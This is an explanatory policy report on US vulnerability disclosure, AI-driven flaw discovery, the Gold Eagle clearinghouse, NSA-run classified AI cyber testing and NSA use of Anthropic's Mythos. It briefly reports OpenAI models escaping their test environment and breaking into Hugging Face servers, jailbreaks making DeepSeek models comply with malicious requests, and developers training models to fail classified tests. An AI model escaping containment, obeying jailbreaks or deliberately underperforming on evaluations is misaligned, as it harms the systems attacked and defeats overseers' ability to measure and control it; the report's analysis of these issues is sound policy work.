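The only official count covers the 2023 fiscal year. ODNI's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says the government disclosed 39 flaws, 29 of them new that year. The board had decided in earlier years to keep the other ten. If Ledgett's 90 per cent still applied, the 29 new disclosures would imply that the board kept about three others, which fits Healey's estimate.

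But the page omits how many flaws the board kept in 2023, how many it held in total, how long it had held the ten it released, and how many flaws skipped the review. The congressional intelligence committees receive some of this information in a classified report. Senator Ron Wyden's office told Zero Day that even this report lacks the information the committees need to oversee the process. The public also cannot learn how often agencies that hack outvote agencies that defend against hacking.

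The law also requires the government to publish how many of the disclosed flaws the software's makers later fixed. ODNI says the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. This gap is strange because the purpose of disclosing a flaw is to get it fixed.

A percentage also counts every flaw equally. If the government disclosed 99 minor flaws and kept EternalBlue, it could truthfully report a disclosure rate of 99 per cent.

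### Lost intelligence and rediscovery

A flaw in widely used software can give an agency access to targets it cannot otherwise reach, and once a patch closes it, finding a replacement may take months. Rival governments also keep flaws. *Crash (exploit) and burn*, an Atlantic Council study (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), calls zero-days "a strategic resource" in the competition between the United States and China. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of software and network equipment to report new flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours. If the United States disclosed every flaw it found, it would give up its own supply while China kept collecting them.

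The main argument on the other side is that somebody else may find the same flaw. Its strength depends on how often that happens, and two studies from 2017 give very different estimates.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, obtained data on more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and kept for hacking, and compared them with flaws that had become public. On average a flaw remained usable for 6.9 years, and after a year outsiders had found only about 5.7 per cent of the group's flaws. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked at more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, Android phones and the software that contained Heartbleed, and counted how often two people had reported the same one. They put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent a year.

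The gap becomes very large over the time an agency may keep a flaw. If the yearly chance stays constant, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within five years is

- 1 − 0.943<sup>5</sup> ≈ 25 per cent at RAND's rate
- 1 − 0.85<sup>5</sup> ≈ 56 per cent at the lower of the other two rates
- 1 − 0.80<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67 per cent at the higher one.

Neither study directly measured how often outsiders find the flaws an agency keeps secret. RAND could count only rediscoveries that became public, so it missed any that foreign agencies kept quiet, and its figure is probably too low. Herr and his colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to software makers, often for a reward. Many researchers search the same popular products with the same tools, so they often find the same easy flaws. An agency's best flaws are probably harder to find, which would make this figure too high for them.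 The government could settle much of the argument by publishing the rate for flaws it has kept, but it has not.

Even a flaw that nobody else would have rediscovered becomes dangerous once an agency uses it or stores it badly, because others can then get it from the agency. The Shadow Brokers had the NSA's finished EternalBlue tool and did not find the flaw themselves. A target can also learn from an attack. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using a version of other NSA tools against Windows since March 2016, a year before Microsoft's patch, and had possibly copied them from network traffic during an NSA operation.

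### Models that find flaws in bulk

All these estimates date from when people found flaws more or less one at a time. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model Anthropic introduced in April 2026, found thousands of unknown flaws in testing. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* describes a forecast of how many flaws the main public catalogue will list in 2026, and notes that only a small share need urgent action.

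AI has also found flaws that people had missed for years. In October 2026 researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find two flaws, both more than a decade old, in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. In November Oracle patched a series of flaws in Java, which most large companies use. A startup called Calif had found them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, according to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026).

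AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. RAND's average of seven years reflected a time when few people were looking and they worked slowly, but thousands of people can now search the same code with similar models. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, makes the same point from the hackers' perspective. An agency with a strong model can also replace a disclosed flaw more quickly, so it loses less by disclosing. But if AI eventually removes most flaws from common software, the few that remain will be more valuable to agencies, which will be more reluctant to disclose them.

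Many flaws, however, remain unpatched after they are found. Moussouris's *Gold Eagle* (Luta Security) reports that software makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's list, or about 6 per cent. Attackers can move much faster. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher says his team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed.

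### The clearinghouse

The US government responded with a national clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which also made the NSA the judge of AI hacking ability, required the Treasury to set it up within 30 days. The Treasury had to consult the director of the NSA, the national cyber director and the head of CISA, the civilian agency that protects American infrastructure from hackers. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws so that participants do not duplicate work, checks the results, and helps get patches written and distributed. Companies take part voluntarily.

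Gold Eagle opened in mid-July 2026. The White House announcement (2026) lists the Department of War as a partner but does not mention the NSA. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run the initiative day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, and that the initiative could not order companies to fix flaws.

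Reports come in through a system at Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff have handled software flaws for decades. Moussouris thinks there are too few analysts for the work, so reports could wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Corridor, sees no need for the clearinghouse and would rather reverse the administration's cuts to CISA's staff. Others see some value in it. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, considers telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it an important government job. These views appear in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

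Moussouris also warns that a central store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries". EternalBlue shows that this risk is serious, since the NSA could not keep its own tools safe despite having far more experience of guarding secrets than the Treasury. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) favours leaving disclosure to companies and researchers, and points to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could repair their own software. With no single store, a thief would get fewer flaws at once, but small open-source projects without early access would get less help.

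The order does not say whether the NSA may use what the clearinghouse collects. It contains no equivalent of the NCSC's promise to disclose everything that outsiders report. It also says the clearinghouse will discover flaws itself, but not whether those flaws must go through the equities process. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used Gold Eagle's reports for spying. But if a flaw waits three months for an analyst, anyone who can read the report can exploit it during that time, and companies that take part voluntarily can stop if they suspect this is happening. The NSA would lose little from a written ban on using reported flaws, since software makers should be patching them anyway.

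### Whether the old process can handle the volume

Daniel and Healey argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the equities process must change because so many flaws are now being found. The process was built for a few dozen flaws a year. If an agency's models found 1,600 valid flaws in a year, about as many as on Anthropic's list, the secretariat would have to circulate more than six a day over 250 working days, and each agency would have about 32 awaiting its answer at any time. If the board still disclosed 90 per cent, the government could go on quoting that reassuring figure, but it would keep 160 flaws a year instead of about three, and the board would have to review them all again the following year.

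Agencies could avoid most of this work by automatically disclosing each flaw unless someone asks within a few days to keep it secret. The board would then discuss only those requests, and could limit how many flaws agencies keep. That would solve the government's problem but send many more reports to software makers, who already cannot keep up. Agencies would need to report the most dangerous flaws first, preferably with a tested patch, and start counting how many the makers fix.

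The yearly review is harder to defend. A model released in June may easily find a flaw that no public model could find in January, but under the present rules the board need not reconsider the flaw until its next annual review, unless the government learns that someone is already exploiting it. Whenever a developer gives the NSA early access to a new model, the agency could run it on the software that contains the flaws it has kept secret, and tell the software's makers about any the model finds before the public gets access.

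## The 2026 US order that made AI cyber testing classified

Besides providing for the clearinghouse, Executive Order 14409 required the government, in Section 3, to test AI models for hacking ability through a classified process. It gave the main decision to the director of the NSA. Until then, a civilian body, CAISI, had led this work and published some of its findings.

### The civilian arrangement

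CAISI depends on agreements with developers to get models before release. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed.

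The NSA already took part in this work through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce that CAISI chairs. NIST says the members lend experts and equipment, develop new tests and run joint red-teaming exercises, on subjects from nuclear and biological weapons to hacking. CAISI's agreements also allow it to test models in classified facilities. So CAISI, a civilian body, could already draw on the NSA's secret knowledge and publish whatever did not depend on it.

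In September 2025, for example, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most secure of them complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets round a model's refusals. The American models in the comparison complied with 8 per cent. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a reader who suspected the agency of favouring American products could run the same model with a jailbreak and count how often it complied. The American results were harder to reproduce, because companies often replace the models behind their services, but readers could still see what CAISI had compared and argue about whether the comparison was fair.

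The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that CAISI's early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every leading developer.

### What section 3 says

The White House issued the order on 2 June 2026 and gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the new system. They had to consult several others, including the director of NIST, but CAISI got no leading role. Daniel Remler called this "a mystery" in a line-by-line commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (2026), a think tank. CISA was poorly equipped to balance the NSA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

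The three bodies must create and maintain "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which testers score every model the same way. The bodies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no other definition of the term, so the public does not know which models it covers.

The next sentence reads "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", after consulting other officials. It is unclear how much this covers. Read narrowly, it lets the director set the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) interprets it as letting the director decide which models meet the threshold, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as covering both decisions. The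 order also tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, believes the director makes that decision too. If all these readings are right, one official sets the threshold, decides which models meet it and controls who sees the assessments.

The second part of section 3 calls for a voluntary framework for developers. Suppose a company plans to release a new model to selected banks and software makers on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. In August it can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access from 1 September, because the order allows access up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", in this case the banks and software makers. The company and the government choose these partners together.

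An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but President Trump cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks, who reportedly led opposition to that draft, said developers could comply with a 30-day period without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

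Section 3 also says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer may refuse to take part. But Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, pointed out that only the access is voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA can label a model without telling the developer its score. Vivek Chilukuri, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, noted that the order does not say what happens if a company disagrees, and the order expressly gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. George Davida's 1978 secrecy order was just as hard to contest, but it threatened him with prison, whereas the AI label by itself forbids nothing.

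Refusing may still hurt a developer. Caleb Withers, another commentator, wrote that developers would keep in mind the other ways the government could reward or punish them. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Chilukuri had the opposite worry, that voluntary rules leave national security to the goodwill of a few companies.

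### What the tests leave out

The classified tests cover only hacking. James Sanders, also at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that this leaves out other risks people expect from AI, such as help with making biological weapons. CAISI and TRAINS can still study those risks, but section 3 does not require tests for them or use them as grounds for giving a model a special label.

The order also leaves out alignment. The Congressional Research Service sees it as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes whether a model follows human values, to protecting AI and other systems against attack. A score for hacking ability does not show whether a model will hack without being asked. The NSA would label a model that is very good at hacking but reliably stays within its instructions, even if a weaker model that ignores its instructions were more likely to cause an accident.

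Section 3 also covers only models that a company plans to release to someone else. Developers use new models internally for months, often for their own research, and Sanders warned that the order might encourage them to keep more models in-house. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Section 3 did not require OpenAI to have the models' hacking ability measured, and even a perfect measurement would not have shown that they would do this.

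The fourth omission is open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In August the White House told developers that its testing programme would not include these models. On the same day the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that he wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. A warning before release would be more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. One argument for still leaving open-weight models out is that outsiders can test them freely after release.

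### CAISI stops publishing

The order followed a dispute between the spy agencies and the Commerce Department about who should evaluate models. The *Washington Post* reported the dispute in May 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). CAISI was already losing influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and that in May the Commerce Department took a section about the new testing agreements off its website without explanation.

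On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials worried that criminals or foreign states might use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to go on testing models and sharing results with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had simply given CAISI's existing job to a new group.

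Budd objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, with a copy to the director of the NSA. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to protect infrastructure, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His second argument suggests that secrecy does not always favour national security, because companies considering a Chinese model cannot learn about its risks from a classified report.

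CAISI then lost another leader. Chris Fall, who had announced the May agreements, left after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

### The unpublished framework

The order classifies the benchmarks but does not require the voluntary framework to be secret. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. The official would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official added that even if things were unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

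The next day officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Researchers and uninvited companies did not learn the terms. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) added that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

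Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The defendants are the Treasury, part of the Commerce Department and two White House offices, but not the NSA. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the rules for choosing trusted partners and the legal basis for the system. It says that the group does not want the classified tests or the threshold.

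The complaint argues that secrecy also hinders safety work. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published an analysis of about 1,300 records of what the agents did. Other developers could learn from both, but they could not find out whether the government tested for the same failure or whether their planned fixes would conflict with its framework.

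In mid-September the government sent the group 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower list of documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on that list. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

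| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies that name trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

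The refusal is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. The framework may include a few classified details about the tests, but the government could normally black those out and release the rest. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the document after the group asked for it, which the Obama administration's order on classification allows only under the direction of senior officials. The government wrote in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which is not the wording for any of the order's three classification levels. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

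The messages listed in the index name partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model", and the first dates from five weeks before the framework was finished. The government was therefore helping to decide who got early access to at least one covered model before it had settled the rules. It took the partners' names from confidential customer lists, so the companies seem to have proposed many of them. The only legal authority the government cited was a draft written nine days before the president signed the final order, and it withheld that draft.

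### A larger role for the intelligence agencies

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models". Defense One reported that he did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model over the internet, running a copy on the NSA's own computers or testing it before release. The NSA already used some of these companies' models in its own work, so it was a customer as well as an evaluator.

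By December the NSA's influence seemed to go well beyond the order. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime but approved of the cooperation behind it. The article doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't check whether they were dangerous. If the report is right, the ban on mandatory licensing has had less effect than its wording suggests. Officials may not need a licensing rule if companies know that refusing a request could lose them government contracts or lead to export controls.

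President Trump also put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of what he calls the Super Intelligence Task Force. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice. An official from a civilian department might have been more willing to question the NSA's judgments about models, but less able to understand the secret evidence for them.

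The public also cannot easily judge what the testing costs. The order provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets, and the NSA's budget is classified. The Congressional Research Service told Congress that the order does not make clear what resources are needed.

### Arguments for classified tests

A test loses value once its tasks are public, and replacing them is expensive. If a developer trains a model on the tasks, or on web pages that discuss them, the model can score well by remembering the answers. A company that wanted to avoid the label could also train its model to fail those particular tasks.

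This is a good reason to hide the questions, but it doesn't require the government to hide everything else. Sanders called the classified process "unusual", noting that evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, even for hacking tests. An evaluator can publish the number and types of tasks, the time allowed, the tools the model had and a few retired examples without giving away any answers.

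The second argument is that the tests would draw on secret knowledge. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work, partly because it spies on them, and it knows which of its own methods succeed against well-defended targets. Tests based on this knowledge should predict real danger better than tests based on public competitions. But if the tests leaked, a foreign agency could work out which of its operations the NSA had noticed. Even a score alone could help an attacker choose which model to steal.

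Much of this is convincing, but it applies to some results more than others. Reporting that a model solved 30 of 50 tasks reveals little about where the tasks came from. Developers already publish scores on other hacking tests when they release models, so attackers have a rough idea of which models are good at hacking. The exception is a result that points to a particular unpatched flaw, which testers could leave out while publishing the rest.

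Defenders of the order also point to the NSA's skills. VandeHei writes that no other federal agency has the expertise and staff to red-team the best models. Codebreakers and professional hackers can spot dangerous behaviour that a civilian tester might miss. But CAISI's 40 evaluations show that a civilian body can do much of this testing, and TRAINS already gave it a way to borrow the NSA's experts. The administration that issued the order also contributed to the shortage of civilian skill by cutting CISA and removing one of CAISI's leaders. Remler accepted that the NSA had the expertise but could not see why it should make the decisions in CAISI's place.

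### Arguments against, and possible remedies

Nobody outside can repeat a classified test. Imagine that the NSA labels any model that can solve more than half of a certain kind of task, and that a new model solves 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. With so few tasks, chance matters a great deal. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40) ≈ 15 percentage points

so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent, on either side of the threshold. With 160 tasks and the same success rate the margin falls to about 8 points, and the evidence would support the label. If the NSA published the number of tasks, any statistician could point out the problem. When people learn only that a model is covered, or learn nothing at all, they can't tell a careful measurement from a lucky one.

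Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to notice when the threshold changes. Sanders explained that a fixed threshold will cover more models as other developers catch up, while a rising one will cover only the most advanced. Either choice could be sensible. But if the NSA labelled one company's model in June and left a rival's similar model unlabelled in December, outsiders could not tell whether it had raised the threshold, judged the rival's model weaker or favoured the rival.

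Private evaluators reduce this problem because they can still test many of the same models and publish their findings. But they usually depend on developers for access, and a developer can choose evaluators it likes. A published government test provides a useful independent comparison, and the halt at CAISI removed it just as the government began to rely on a secret test.

The NSA also has a direct interest in a low threshold, which would give it early access to more models that it could use for hacking. The order subjects this access to limits on "use" but leaves the details to the framework. Only people who have read the framework know whether the NSA may use an unreleased model on foreign targets during the 30 days or may only test it. Defenders of this arrangement can reply that the NSA also protects military networks, which gives it a strong reason to judge dangerous models accurately,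 and that the director has to consult other officials. Those officials all come from within the government, and most have fewer experts than the NSA.

Developers are best placed to notice a mistake because they test their own models and know them well. But they may not see their scores, and the framework may require them to stay silent. They also have good reasons not to anger an agency that can delay a release or become a large customer. Independent researchers can complain more freely but don't have the evidence.

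Foreign governments have similar doubts. Remler warned that putting an intelligence agency in charge "may not send the right message" to allies considering American technology. A German hospital group may reasonably wonder whether the NSA approved a model because it was safe or because the agency knew how to exploit it. There is no evidence that the NSA has tampered with a model in this way, but it has asked the public to trust its secret judgments before, and its assurances about Dual EC have made people warier. Britain and other close allies may learn more through private channels that are closed to their citizens.

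Testers may need confidential details of how a model works, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting these details in government systems creates a target for thieves. A stolen frontier model with its safeguards removed would be worse than the stolen EternalBlue in one respect, because no software patch could make the model harmless.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed that outside assessors check the standards. It suggested research centres that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which have secure buildings, experienced staff and no financial dependence on AI companies. Their checks would catch technical errors without revealing secrets, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. But several of these centres depend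 on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they are more independent of the developers than of the agency whose work they would be checking. The group also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, which seems easy to justify because a company cannot apply for a status without knowing its requirements.

CAISI could provide a more independent check by running its own unclassified test on every model the NSA examines, using different tasks and publishing its methods and scores. The results would often differ slightly, and the NSA might know something that explains a large difference. But if the NSA repeatedly labelled models that did poorly on the public test, or passed over models that did well, Congress and cleared reviewers would know which decisions to examine. CAISI already has the agreements and experience to do this, but it would need permission to publish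 again.

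## The NSA as a user and builder of advanced models

The NSA uses AI models in its own work and evaluates them for the government, but the public knows little about how. No public evidence shows that the NSA, GCHQ or any other signals intelligence agency has trained a frontier model. In the publicly known cases, the agencies used a commercial model as it was or had it adapted. Their budgets and computing centres are secret, so outsiders can't rule out a frontier model built in-house, but what is known about their computers makes one unlikely.

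### Why the agencies buy their models

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips for the spy agencies, according to a *New York Times* report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The CIA, the NSA and other agencies had too few of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a copy of one, so the agencies were presumably not training a rival to OpenAI's latest model on those networks. The money will not help quickly, because Congress still had to approve it and data centres for classified work are slow to upgrade.

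*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, which Vinh Nguyen wrote with Horowitz, describes the government as a customer for AI that it did not design, could not reproduce and would find hard to give up. Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer. He could not have mentioned a secret NSA training programme, but if one existed, he would have had little need to describe the government this way. According to Defense One, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in his August talk that the agency had used AI in various forms for decades. Much of that was probably older, narrower software, such as programs that sort intercepted messages.

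To put a commercial model on a classified network, the developer supplies a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A cleared contractor then runs the copy in a data centre with no internet connection. In 2024 Microsoft revealed that it had done this for American intelligence agencies with a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4. GZERO Media's *Tinker Tailor Soldier AI* reported that no company had previously run a large language model entirely cut off from the internet. That year, Palantir and Amazon Web Services also agreed to host Anthropic's Claude on the Defense Department's classified networks, according to Fortune (2026). The version on those networks, Claude for Government, was a modified form of the public model.

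An agency could go further and retrain its copy on secret data. That creates a problem with need-to-know, because an analyst cleared for one project might get an answer drawn from another. A model retrained on Top Secret intercepts would also probably be classified Top Secret too, so most safety researchers and most of the developer's own staff could not examine it.

The NSA's AI Security Center does not appear to build models. The agency has renamed it because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the center's job as defending American AI against foreign hackers and promoting good security practice. It defines the center's subject as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". That could include a model that disobeys its instructions, but the rest of the definition is about digital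 attacks, theft and damage.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Biden had set the earlier rules in a 2024 memorandum known as NSM-25. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* gives its full title, which includes "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". Under Biden, developers voluntarily had their models tested through NIST, and the privacy group EPIC notes that the memorandum stressed human rights, civil liberties and privacy. President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026, three days after he signed the order that made the NSA responsible for judging models' hacking ability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and criticized its "ideological mandates", but Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change in the policies themselves.

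The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military and the intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. They are to adapt commercial or open-source models, but may customise a model or develop one internally where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The NSA may therefore build its own models, but the memorandum does not require it to and does not mention any that it has built.

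The NSA also had to arrange partnerships with willing companies through its AI Security Center by early October. The agency can share threat intelligence with them, run joint red-teaming exercises, and help vet their employees and secure their data centres. This help is valuable because foreign spies target developers, and it gives developers another reason to stay on good terms with an agency that can label their models.

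The memorandum's most important rule for safety requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A commander does not want to lose a tool in the middle of an operation because its maker objects to the operation. But the rule also covers safety fixes. If a developer found that its model sometimes attacks computers that the user has put off limits, it could correct the public version overnight. To correct the NSA's copy, the developer would have to explain the change and wait for approval, and if the copy were on an isolated network, it would also need the agency's help to install the fix. The agency would usually want the fix, though it might hesitate if the corrected model were worse at hacking.

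The memorandum sets good technical standards, requiring AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. Nguyen points out that a standard is only as good as the means of checking it. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence write the testing methods, which the government will publish only "where appropriate". A classified annex is due in early September. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which includes dealing with technical malfunctions, but never uses the term elsewhere, though the annex may. Readers of the public text cannot tell what an agency must do when a model misbehaves, or whether it has to tell the developer.

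### How the NSA kept access to Mythos

Most of what is known about the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos comes from anonymous officials. A much more public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon should have prevented that use. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles. On 27 February he declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes President Trump's instruction that every federal agency "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology.

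The NSA is part of Hegseth's department, so both decisions seemed to apply to it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) reports that a federal court declared the Pentagon's measures unlawful in late March and issued an injunction. But the case continued, and the department kept removing Claude from its systems.

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations but named only 12 of them. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using the model. One source said the agency was among the organisations Anthropic had not named. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the NSA did not respond to either outlet's questions (Kaur, 2026, *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*). TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*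 adds that the agency first ran Mythos on its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's.

By May, unnamed officials were telling the *New York Times* that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to carry on. They gave the chip shortage as a reason, since Mythos could run on older chips the agencies already had. They also said the two sides were completing a classified contract that left out the phrase "any lawful use" and barred the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. The officials said the spy agencies could accept this because the law already restricts what they collect on Americans. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, and officials hoped the Anthropic deal would lead to one with OpenAI.

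The public has not seen the contract, so it is unclear what counts as Americans' data or who decides whether the NSA has broken the rule. The June memorandum makes the second question more important, because a company may still get the government to promise not to use a model in a certain way, but it may not keep a switch to enforce the promise. Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI had already conceded this point about its own Pentagon contract. OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but a company can do that only if it finds out about the breach.

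On the same day as the memorandum, the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites the newspaper as saying that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, possibly against networks in China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) also describes them as embedded in the agency. If the report is right, the NSA does more than use a finished product, but adapting Anthropic's model is still far from training one.

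### The interruption in June

A week later the government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic responded by pausing both for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). On 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5 too, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them thought the agency might keep earlier versions under older arrangements. The president had just demanded that no company be able to switch off a model the agencies depended on, but his administration's order led to that outcome.

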